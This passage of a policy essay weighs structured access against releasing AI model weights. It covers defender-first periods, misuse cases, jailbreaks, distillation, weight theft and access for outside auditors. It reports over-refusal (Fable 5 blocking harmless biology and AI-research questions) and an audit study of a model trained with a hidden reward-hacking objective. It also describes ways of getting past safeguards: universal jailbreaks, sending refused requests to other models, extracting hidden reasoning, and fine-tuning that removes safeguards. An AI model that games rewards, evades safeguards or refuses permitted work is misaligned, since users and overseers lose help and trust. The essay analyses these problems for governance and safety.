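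A public release also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, which rules out such shared events. If both groups get their substitutes mainly from foreign releases, their waits should be much closer together than 1.05 and 1.43 years. Adversaries' advantage would then come mostly from theft and other secret routes, or from putting a new model to use faster.

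### The odds that a defender-first period works

A defender-first period, like the one for Mythos Preview, works only if the selected defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute for the model or the developer publishes the weights.

Suppose defenders finish at a rate of $\mu$ per year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of $\lambda_S$, and the period lasts $\tau$ years. The probability that a defender finishes within a very short time $dt$ around time $t$ is $\mu e^{-\mu t}\,dt$. The probability that the adversary still has nothing at that moment is $e^{-\lambda_S t}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole period gives

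$$\int_0^{\tau} \mu e^{-\mu t} e^{-\lambda_S t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

The fraction in front is the probability that the defender beats the adversary if there is no time limit. The part in brackets is the probability that at least one of them finishes before the period ends.

If a defender needs two years on average ($\mu = 0.5$), an adversary needs three months ($\lambda_S = 4$), and the period lasts one year, the fraction is 0.5/4.5, or one ninth. The bracket is almost 1, so the chance of success is about 11%. Extending the period indefinitely would hardly help, because the adversary has usually won within the first year. Doubling the defender's speed would raise the chance to about 20%. Developers who announce a defender-first period might therefore do more good by paying for extra maintainers than by extending the period.

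The formula describes one typical defender. It doesn't account for patches that fail or for leaks from defenders who got the model early, both of which would lower the odds.

### How much depends on the inputs

Commey compares the total benefit to society of four policies: controlled access, a defender-first period followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal safeguards. With the baseline inputs, a defender-first period of 1.72 years has the highest benefit, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. The model allowed at most two years and the best value was close to that limit, so the 1.72 years isn't a recommendation.

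Commey then varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first period in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and release with hardly any safeguards in 6.8%. These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. The share for controlled access changed a lot with some of the inputs:

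| Input | Controlled access best, lowest quarter of the range | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which adversaries find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Risk of a disaster at the controlled provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

The harm from opportunists and the benefits of access both mattered more in the model than the speed of substitution, although the argument about delay is mostly about speed. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed all the ranges and in 32.3% when Commey widened them. Readers can use the model to argue for control if they think opportunistic attacks are very harmful, or for release if they care more about the benefits of access, so it is more useful for showing which facts they disagree about.

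### Foreign rivals and the rule about other people's publications

Commey's rates include the chance that a rival will publish an equivalent model. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ignore that chance, a rule that makes the most sense for laboratories that can influence one another.

An American company has less influence over Moonshot or Z.ai, which answer to another government and have their own commercial reasons to publish. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the United States gave up open-weight models, the world would use Chinese ones with weaker safeguards. Hedlin wants the US government to promise developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet safety standards. This is a reasonable case for publishing a model that has stronger safeguards and is no more dangerous than what people can already download,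 but it doesn't justify publishing a more dangerous one, which would give attackers new capabilities.

Foreign companies can also be influenced. Z.ai openly opposes restricting such models, but its two-week delay was a small defender-first period. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Two weeks is too short for most repairs, but the delay suggests that the idea of giving defenders a head start had spread to China without any agreement.

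Kimi K3 is a good reason to keep part of the rule. In July 2026 the argument that withholding was pointless because an equivalent would soon be free was nearly right for general ability but wrong for hacking. A developer who made that argument from K3's coding scores and published a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have given attackers something they couldn't get from K3. "Somebody else will publish it" is a forecast about a particular ability, and people with a commercial interest in publishing are likely to make it too early.

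The rule therefore seems too strict for a single decision when the rival is abroad and has agreed to nothing. In that case, a laboratory should count a rival's model only if tests show that it matches the dangerous ability in question, and only once people can download it or its developer has set a release date. Even then, withholding may be worthwhile. It no longer keeps the ability from a hostile state that already has a substitute, and it may deprive defenders of a tool, but it can still slow down opportunists.

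### The data that would settle it

Commey recommends recording four dates for every important model: when its developer announced it, when people could use it online, when the weights became public, and when attackers and defenders each began using it. The first three are usually easy to find. For attackers, the fourth would have to come from investigations of real break-ins, where investigators can sometimes tell from the traces which model the intruders used. For defenders, researchers could ask a random sample of hospitals, banks and software maintainers when they first had a model as good as Mythos Preview, and how they got it. They could also measure how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work and how long it takes to get an exemption, because defenders don't really have access to a model that refuses their requests.

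The harm from opportunists is harder to measure, but researchers could use the release of GLM-5.3's weights to try. They could compare attacks by unskilled people before and after August 2026, using kinds of crime that the model doesn't help with as a control. If the attacks it helps with clearly rose and the others didn't, that would be strong evidence that withholding such a model protects people even when governments and organised criminals can get one elsewhere. If there were no such rise, and small defenders waited much longer than skilled attackers, the case for withholding would be weak.

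## Do controls on a hosted model hold?

Withholding a model's weights delays attackers only if the hosted version doesn't give them the same help. Shevlane expected hosts to prevent this by monitoring use, banning people who break the rules and removing capabilities that turn out to be harmful. For several years the best evidence on whether such controls work was OpenAI's experience with GPT-3. AI companies have since published many more cases, including some in which people they had banned soon came back.

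### Misuse that companies detected

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users.

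Anthropic stopped both operations, but only after they had done a lot of harm. The dating apps were hard to detect because the studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud wasn't apparent from any single conversation. OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2020 with the student who secretly posted articles written by GPT-3.

These are the cases Anthropic found most notable, so they don't show what share of misuse it catches. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The filters on those models may have kept criminals away, or criminals may have used the models without Anthropic noticing.

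Bans often don't last. One developer gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the developer was back within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that also came back after a ban. Anthropic can now make suspicious users prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. It has also tightened its checks on student accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, because fraudsters often posed as these customers.

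People who meet a refusal can also try another company's model. When Claude would refuse a request, the virologists' platform sent it to a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work, so each company may see only part of an operation. ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Such a refusal protects the victim only if the user can't get equally good help elsewhere.

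### How strong the filters are

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Testers measure how strong these safeguards are by how long an expert needs to find a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past them for a wide range of harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. But the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours. Protection is much weaker in areas where companies have invested less. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for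 biological misuse requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

Controls that take an expert several hours to break would probably stop a novice, but not an intelligence service. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems, so a well-equipped attacker may already need less human effort than that. Joint tests by the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses in the companies' protections against biological misuse, though a host can repair such weaknesses for all its users at once.

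### Whom the filters block by mistake

A filter that catches nearly all dangerous requests can still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks, because dangerous requests are rare. If a share $h$ of requests is harmful, and the filter catches a share $s$ of those but also blocks a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of blocked requests that really are harmful is

$$\frac{hs}{hs + (1-h)f}.$$

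Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Then only about 1% of the blocked requests are harmful. This is a good reason for Anthropic to pass blocked requests to a weaker model instead of banning everyone who sends one.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about symptoms or laboratory results, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August a new filter cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests but gives no figure for the ones it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made misuse easier.

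Fable 5 still doesn't answer professional questions about virology, toxicology or the design of molecules. In these fields the same request can come from someone developing a medicine or a poison. Anthropic's September report describes two research programmes on toxins that its filter hardly hindered, because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users, and it has started a programme to verify life scientists. This amounts to conceding that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad ones in some of the most dangerous fields.

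The filters did work in another case. A researcher trying to adapt bird flu to mammals used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help.

Users can't work around a mistaken block if they don't know about it. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard on requests about developing advanced language models. After complaints from AI researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, as Fortune (2026) reported.

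### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a hosted model's abilities by distillation, without obtaining the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

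Anthropic's September report gives much larger numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The total is more than eleven times the February figure, though some of the increase may come from better detection. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is fewer than 900 a day per account, which a busy programmer's AI agents might also send. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another.

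Anthropic competes with all these companies, but the US government has made similar accusations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies, including four in the table. They said distillation had considerably shortened the time these companies needed to develop their models.

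The copiers particularly want a model's *reasoning*, the working it writes out before it answers, because it is valuable training material, so companies hide or summarise it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, reports that outsiders had extracted hidden reasoning from its models by manipulating conversations with them, without breaking into any database or defeating its encryption. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July. According to Semafor, OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who grade its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of training text.

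Z.ai's preparations for GLM-5.3, the open-weight model it trained to find software flaws, show that these defences can work, but that one company's defences may achieve little on their own. Anthropic says Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to another American company's best model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say how much this contributed to GLM-5.3. But if a copier can choose among several similar hosted models, what it can learn depends largely on the one with the weakest safeguards.

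Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Vetting customers seems to protect against copying better than looking for copiers among millions of users, but it also excludes far more legitimate users.

### Stolen weights and fine-tuned models

Stealing the weights would give an attacker the whole model instead of an imitation, and would remove every control on its use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about a terabyte. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who took more data than that from a technology company, so file size offers little protection if nobody is monitoring the network. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the systems that hold model weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software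 flaws.

The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that Claude's weights were well protected, since a company that already had them would hardly need millions of Claude's answers. The campaigns provide little evidence about theft by intelligence services, which could keep a stolen model secret. Nobody has published a good estimate of how likely such a theft is, though that likelihood greatly affects how long withholding the weights delays the most capable attackers.

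Customers can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, even if they never get the weights. OpenAI checks the training examples that customers submit, but in 2023 such checks were not enough to prevent this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's service with ten examples, for less than \$0.20. They also found that harmless training examples could weaken the safeguards by accident. A host can respond by offering fine-tuning only on weaker models or only to vetted customers. It can also keep running its separate filters on the altered model, because the customer's training doesn't change them.

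### Safeguards on downloaded models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out any separate filter, so only the safeguards in the weights remain. Researchers have repeatedly removed these in minutes and for tens of dollars. *Beyond the Binary* adds that ordinary users can unintentionally weaken them while adapting a model, and that standard tests often miss the change.

The most promising countermeasure has been to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of terms to find documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, and a classifier to decide which of them to remove. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats,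 more than ten times as much as earlier defences had. They also did no worse on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the request, for example from a web search. A larger model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Other researchers later gave an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance by rearranging its weights, so it isn't clear that missing knowledge explains the result.

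When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it assumed that the safeguards would fail. Even a deliberately harmful version of the model did worse overall than the hosted model o3. Such a test is a sounder basis for releasing weights than a safeguard that attackers might remove. But it justifies release only if the model's full abilities are acceptable, and it would have counted against publishing a model like Mythos.

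A hosted model's controls are clearly stronger than an open-weight model's, though attackers can get past both. An expert may need hours to bypass a hosted model's best filters, and the company may notice the bypass and repair the filters. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies that others have altered.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Events in June 2026 tested Shevlane's claim that a host can withdraw a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past its safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their discovery prompted the US export order of 12 June. Anthropic then switched off Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26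 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The withdrawal worked technically, and the company used the time to train a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Neither step would have affected downloaded copies.

The suspension probably prevented little harm, though. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but others can check it because most of the models are public. Anthropic also says that American government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

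The episode also doesn't show that a company would withdraw a popular model on its own because people were using it to do harm. The government ordered this withdrawal because of a demonstration, before anyone had reported an attack. Companies do ban individual accounts when they find harm, but we can't tell from the 2026 case how long one would hesitate before withdrawing a whole model that its customers depend on.

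### The cost in privacy

To detect misuse, a host has to examine what its customers write and often keep a record of it. Some businesses buy services under *zero data retention*, a promise that the host won't store their requests. The platform for virologists used such a service to hide its content, and some of its users could still reach Claude that way after the May ban. Anthropic now argues that hosts need to keep some data to offer advanced biological abilities safely. A drug company keeping its research secret would ask for the same protection as a laboratory hiding a weapons programme.

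Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says AI companies can learn things about secret research that governments can't, and that this information could support diplomacy or, in extreme cases, police action. Such searches might help stop a weapons programme, but they also mean a company can read scientists' unpublished ideas and pass information about them to a government.

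Customers also have to trust the host. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, an engineer, had unknowingly exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Anyone running Kimi on their own computers would have avoided this.

The loss of privacy seems worth accepting for a few very dangerous abilities, especially if software does most of the checking and people read only the exchanges it flags. It is much harder to justify for a model that is no more dangerous than models already available to download, since a criminal can switch to one of those while a hospital's records still pass through the host's computers.

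### What independent tests would have to show

A company can count only the misuse it notices, so its reports can't show how much it misses. Independent testers could find out by imitating criminals. They would open accounts without telling the company's monitoring staff and attempt harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. They would record how many tasks they finished, how soon the company banned them, and what it cost to return. They would need to report results for novices and experts separately, because a filter may stop one group and hardly slow the other.

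Three groups of testers with the same skills and budget would attempt the same tasks. One would use the hosted model with its controls on, another would use it with the controls off, and the third would use the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If testers facing the controls did nearly as well as those using the hosted model without them, the controls would be failing. If they did no better than testers using the open-weight model, the hosted model would be adding little danger.

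Testers would also have to measure false refusals on real requests from hospitals, laboratories and software maintainers, with outside specialists deciding which requests were harmless. A company should publish the rate of false refusals alongside the share of dangerous requests its filter misses, because it can easily improve either one by making the other worse.

Testers could report individual jailbreaks using the scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a technique by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

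To check a company's defences against distillation, testers could collect a fixed number of the hosted model's answers through ordinary accounts, train a smaller model on them, and measure how much hacking or biological skill it gained. They would then repeat this with the defences switched off. If the two smaller models gained about the same skill, the defences would be doing little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, however well the company guarded its weights.

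## Who decides on access, and can outsiders check the models?

Under structured access, the company that hosts a model and earns money from it normally also makes the rules for its use and decides who may check the company's claims about it. Testers who pose as criminals, for example, need the company's permission, because it would otherwise ban them for breaking its rules. Shevlane acknowledged in 2022 the obvious objection that this gives AI companies a lot of power without making them accountable for how they use it.

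### Power without accountability

A company that controls access can pass off a commercial rule as a safety rule, and its customers often can't tell the difference. For example, the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 affected people who develop language models, including academics who study AI and Anthropic's competitors. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* accepts that companies need some secrecy to recover the cost of training. But it warns that a company controlling both a model and the products around it can use that control to shape standards and make customers more dependent.

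Some of the strongest critics don't think open weights would solve the problem. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argue that only a few companies have the resources to build large AI systems and run them at scale, so even the most open models don't bring democratic access or real competition by themselves. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds that computing power, data and expertise create hierarchies among people who use open models. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), a few companies also decide what to open, when and on what terms. This weakens the case for open weights as a remedy, but it also strengthens the objection to structured access, because companies that already own the computers and the data also get to supervise every use of the model.

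*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that even a responsible platform owner can face demands from, for example, an autocratic government.

### Customers and countries that can be cut off

A democratic government did something similar in June 2026, when the US export order against foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. The next day, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and promised borderless access. The Japanese company Sakana also advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements responses to the order, but only the marketing and perhaps the timing could have been, since such models can't be trained so quickly. Still, the marketing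 suggests what the companies thought customers were worried about.

Some providers block registration from whole countries, as *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* notes, so a hospital in one of those countries may have to download a model instead.

The supply of new downloadable models can also stop. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the proposal as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, but China would control the transfer of the technology abroad and its use on foreign servers. The US order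 had done nearly the reverse, restricting the use of hosted models but not published weights.

If China enforced such a rule strictly, foreigners who now download its models would have to become customers of its hosted services, which China could then cut off. It hasn't enforced one strictly. Within days of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is showing it could stop the flow of open models.

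Running a model also requires suppliers of chips, data centres and software. A September article in Lawfare compares Chinese open-weight models with the telephone networks that Chinese companies built abroad. Ethiopia came to depend on one of these networks, and it needed years and a competing supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. People can keep open-weight models they already have, but they may still depend on one country for the next model and the machines to run it.

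### Shevlane's reply

Shevlane doubts that distributing a technology also distributes power. He uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom and a power. If a laboratory publishes its voice-copying program, everybody gets the freedom to use it, but not the power to decide whether a neighbour copies their voice. "Democratising" AI can therefore mean letting many people use it or letting people decide together how it is used. Publishing the weights lets more people use a model but weakens their collective control over its use.

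This seems right, but Hohfeld also described *immunities*, which prevent others from changing a person's position. A hospital with a downloaded model has something close to an immunity, because nobody can withdraw the model. The foreign customers who lost Fable 5 had none. Shevlane's reply omits immunity, though it is a large part of what people want from open weights.

He also argues that wide availability may help the powerful most. When handcuffs become easier to get, the police benefit, because they are the ones allowed to make arrests. Similarly, an employer can use AI to monitor staff, but staff can't monitor their employer in the same way. Whoever hosts a model could refuse to serve governments that want AI for political repression. The argument works well for surveillance but less well for a general-purpose model, which can explain a lease to a tenant as easily as draft one for a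 landlord. Shevlane acknowledges that there is no simple relationship between wide availability and equality.

He replies, most importantly, that a company can host a model without making all the rules. A shop sells alcohol, but the law decides who is too young to buy it. Similarly, governments or independent civil society bodies could set standards for which capabilities a company offers, in what form and to whom.

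### Do public bodies set the rules now?

The US scheme in which officials help choose early users is voluntary. The June order was compulsory but covered only two Anthropic models, though Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These decisions applied to particular models and set no general standards. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves developers to choose their customers.

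China comes closest to what Shevlane described. A company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public, and companies had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. The October draft would give the state more control over what goes abroad. But the rules also control what models may output, and foreign users have no obvious way to challenge a decision. Public control can therefore shift unaccountable decisions from a company to a government. People affected by a decision also need to know the reasons for it and be able to appeal.

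### What researchers can learn at each level of access

Outsiders can hold a company to account only if they can check whether its claims are true, and how much they can check depends on what they are allowed to see and do.

| Access | What a researcher can do | What remains hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Measure errors, bias and refusals | Rare failures and their causes |
| Probabilities of possible next words | See which answers the model nearly gave | How it calculated them |
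| Fine-tuning | Bring out abilities that safety training hides | Which parts of the model are responsible |
| Activations, the intermediate results inside the model | Look for signs of what the model is representing, such as that it is being tested | Effects of changing the weights |
| Weights | Run almost any experiment, including altering parts of the model | What the training data contained |

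Asking questions is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails on a share $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ random tests reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures a day on a service that handles a million requests a day. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass all 10,000 and still fail more often in use.

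Anthropic tested the value of deeper access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not. This is good evidence that API access can be too little, though only one team was tested that way, and the result doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped.

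In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have access to a model's internals and to related information such as its documentation, training data and internal test results. They also want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can tell whether the auditors spent a week questioning the model or inspected it fully.

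Not every project needs the weights. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers in 2023. They found that lack of access often limited research, but that needs varied greatly by subject. They recommended special research APIs that offer the minimum access each project requires. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists similar needs, including older versions for comparison and the *base model*, which is the model before the company trained it to act as an assistant. A company can offer the base model through an API without releasing the weights.

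Companies have a real reason to be careful, because even probabilities can reveal part of a model. A language model's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers $h$ by a table of weights $W$ to get a score for every word or part of a word it knows:

$$z = Wh.$$

The list $h$ is much shorter than the list of scores $z$, perhaps 2,000 numbers against 50,000. With enough sets of scores, an attacker can work out the length of $h$ and reconstruct $W$, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for under \$20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They recovered only one layer of each model, but the attack shows why a company might limit the probabilities it gives out.

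### Who gets deeper access

Government testers get more access than ordinary customers. In 2025 Anthropic described giving the British and American institutes unprotected versions of its models, details of its safeguards and live scores from its filters. That is enough to test the safeguards seriously. But the arrangement is voluntary, so an institute that criticises the company harshly might fear getting less access next time.

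Academics usually get less access. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), citing work by Bucknall and Trager and by Casper's group, concluded that existing APIs were not deep or flexible enough for much outside research. This may not have changed much since. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* drew on research on open-weight models for more innovative testing methods. When developers hide a model's written reasoning to prevent copying, independent researchers can't see it either, unless they get an exemption.

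Programmes that give selected researchers access can themselves create inequality. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports structured access for academics but raises the question of how to provide it fairly to a wide range of institutions. A well-known professor in California probably has a better chance of an invitation than an equally good researcher in Nairobi.

### Studying a closed model from a distance

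Shevlane had suggested that researchers send their code to a company and get back the results, and was encouraged by a project in which OpenMined and Twitter planned to let outside groups audit Twitter's models and datasets. But access that depends on a company's goodwill can end when the management changes, and later in 2022 Twitter laid off its AI ethics team under a new owner.

Researchers can experiment on a model's internals remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US government-funded facility at Northeastern University in Boston, runs large open-weight models for researchers who lack the hardware. A researcher describes an experiment in code, such as reading or changing the activations in one layer, and the facility runs it on a shared copy of the model and returns the results.

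Because anyone can download these models, the facility doesn't have to keep their weights secret. A company hosting a closed model would have to make sure that the results didn't contain the weights. Limiting how much data each researcher can take out would help. At one gigabyte a week, one researcher would need about 19 years to copy a one-terabyte model. Somebody could still take a valuable part much sooner, or learn secrets of the design, so staff would have to check some of the code and results. Remote access therefore seems practical for vetted researchers, but not yet for everyone who might want to check a company's claims.

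With remote access, researchers still couldn't repeat experiments on retired models. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* warns that even with published weights, an exact repeat may require the same software, settings and hardware.

### Tiers run by regulators

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Chai Toh and Vasu Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation propose that regulators or national AI safety institutes assign each system to one of three tiers. Anyone could use or download tier 1 models, which are meant for learning. Tier 2 models, meant for research and development, would require registration and other controls that tighten as the models become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use tier 3 models, the most capable, and only through recorded, structured access.

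Regulators would rate a system from 1 to 3 on its capability ($T_C$), its autonomy ($T_A$), the possible consequences in its field ($T_D$), and its declared use and safety record ($T_S$). The highest rating decides the tier:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}.$$

Suppose a company offers a tutoring program as a tier 1 system, but the program can also act on the internet for hours without supervision. Its autonomy could put it in tier 3 whatever the company calls it. This stops developers from avoiding restrictions by choosing a harmless label, but it could also shut students out of a good tutor because of an ability they never use. The company could avoid this by offering a version without that ability.

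The proposal doesn't specify the test scores that would separate the tiers, so the hardest work is left to the regulators. Toh and Jain admit that their proposal would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some developers elsewhere would publish anyway. They suggest that an international standards body, modelled on the body that publishes the internet's technical rules, set common criteria.

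China may be developing a similar system. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, officials there are moving towards releasing basic models freely, reviewing the most advanced for security and restricting the most sensitive to domestic use. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary in The Wire China, warns that some of these judgments may be wrong, because nobody has reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities. The regulators Toh and Jain propose would have the same difficulty. They would at least ask developers for evidence of safety, but Toh and Jain say little about how a user or researcher could appeal against a decision.

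### How to tell whether access is accountable

The experiment with the hidden objective suggests a way to test whether outside scrutiny is good enough. An independent laboratory could plant known faults in copies of a company's model and give the copies to auditors with different levels of access. If auditors using the company's normal arrangements found most of the faults, those arrangements would be adequate. If only auditors with the weights found them, the company would have to offer more access or stop citing outside tests as evidence of safety.

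To test whether companies grant access fairly, researchers could send them pairs of applications of equal quality, one for a project likely to make the company look good and one for a project likely to embarrass it, and compare approval rates and decision times. Companies should also publish how many applicants and customers they refuse, with reasons, and how many win on appeal.

None of this makes a company accountable if it can ignore the results. The best evidence of accountability would be a case in which an outside body ordered a company to give a critic access, the company complied, and the critic published unwelcome findings without asking the company's permission. The body would also have to be willing to rule against its own government, for example when officials cut off foreign hospitals' access without giving a reason.
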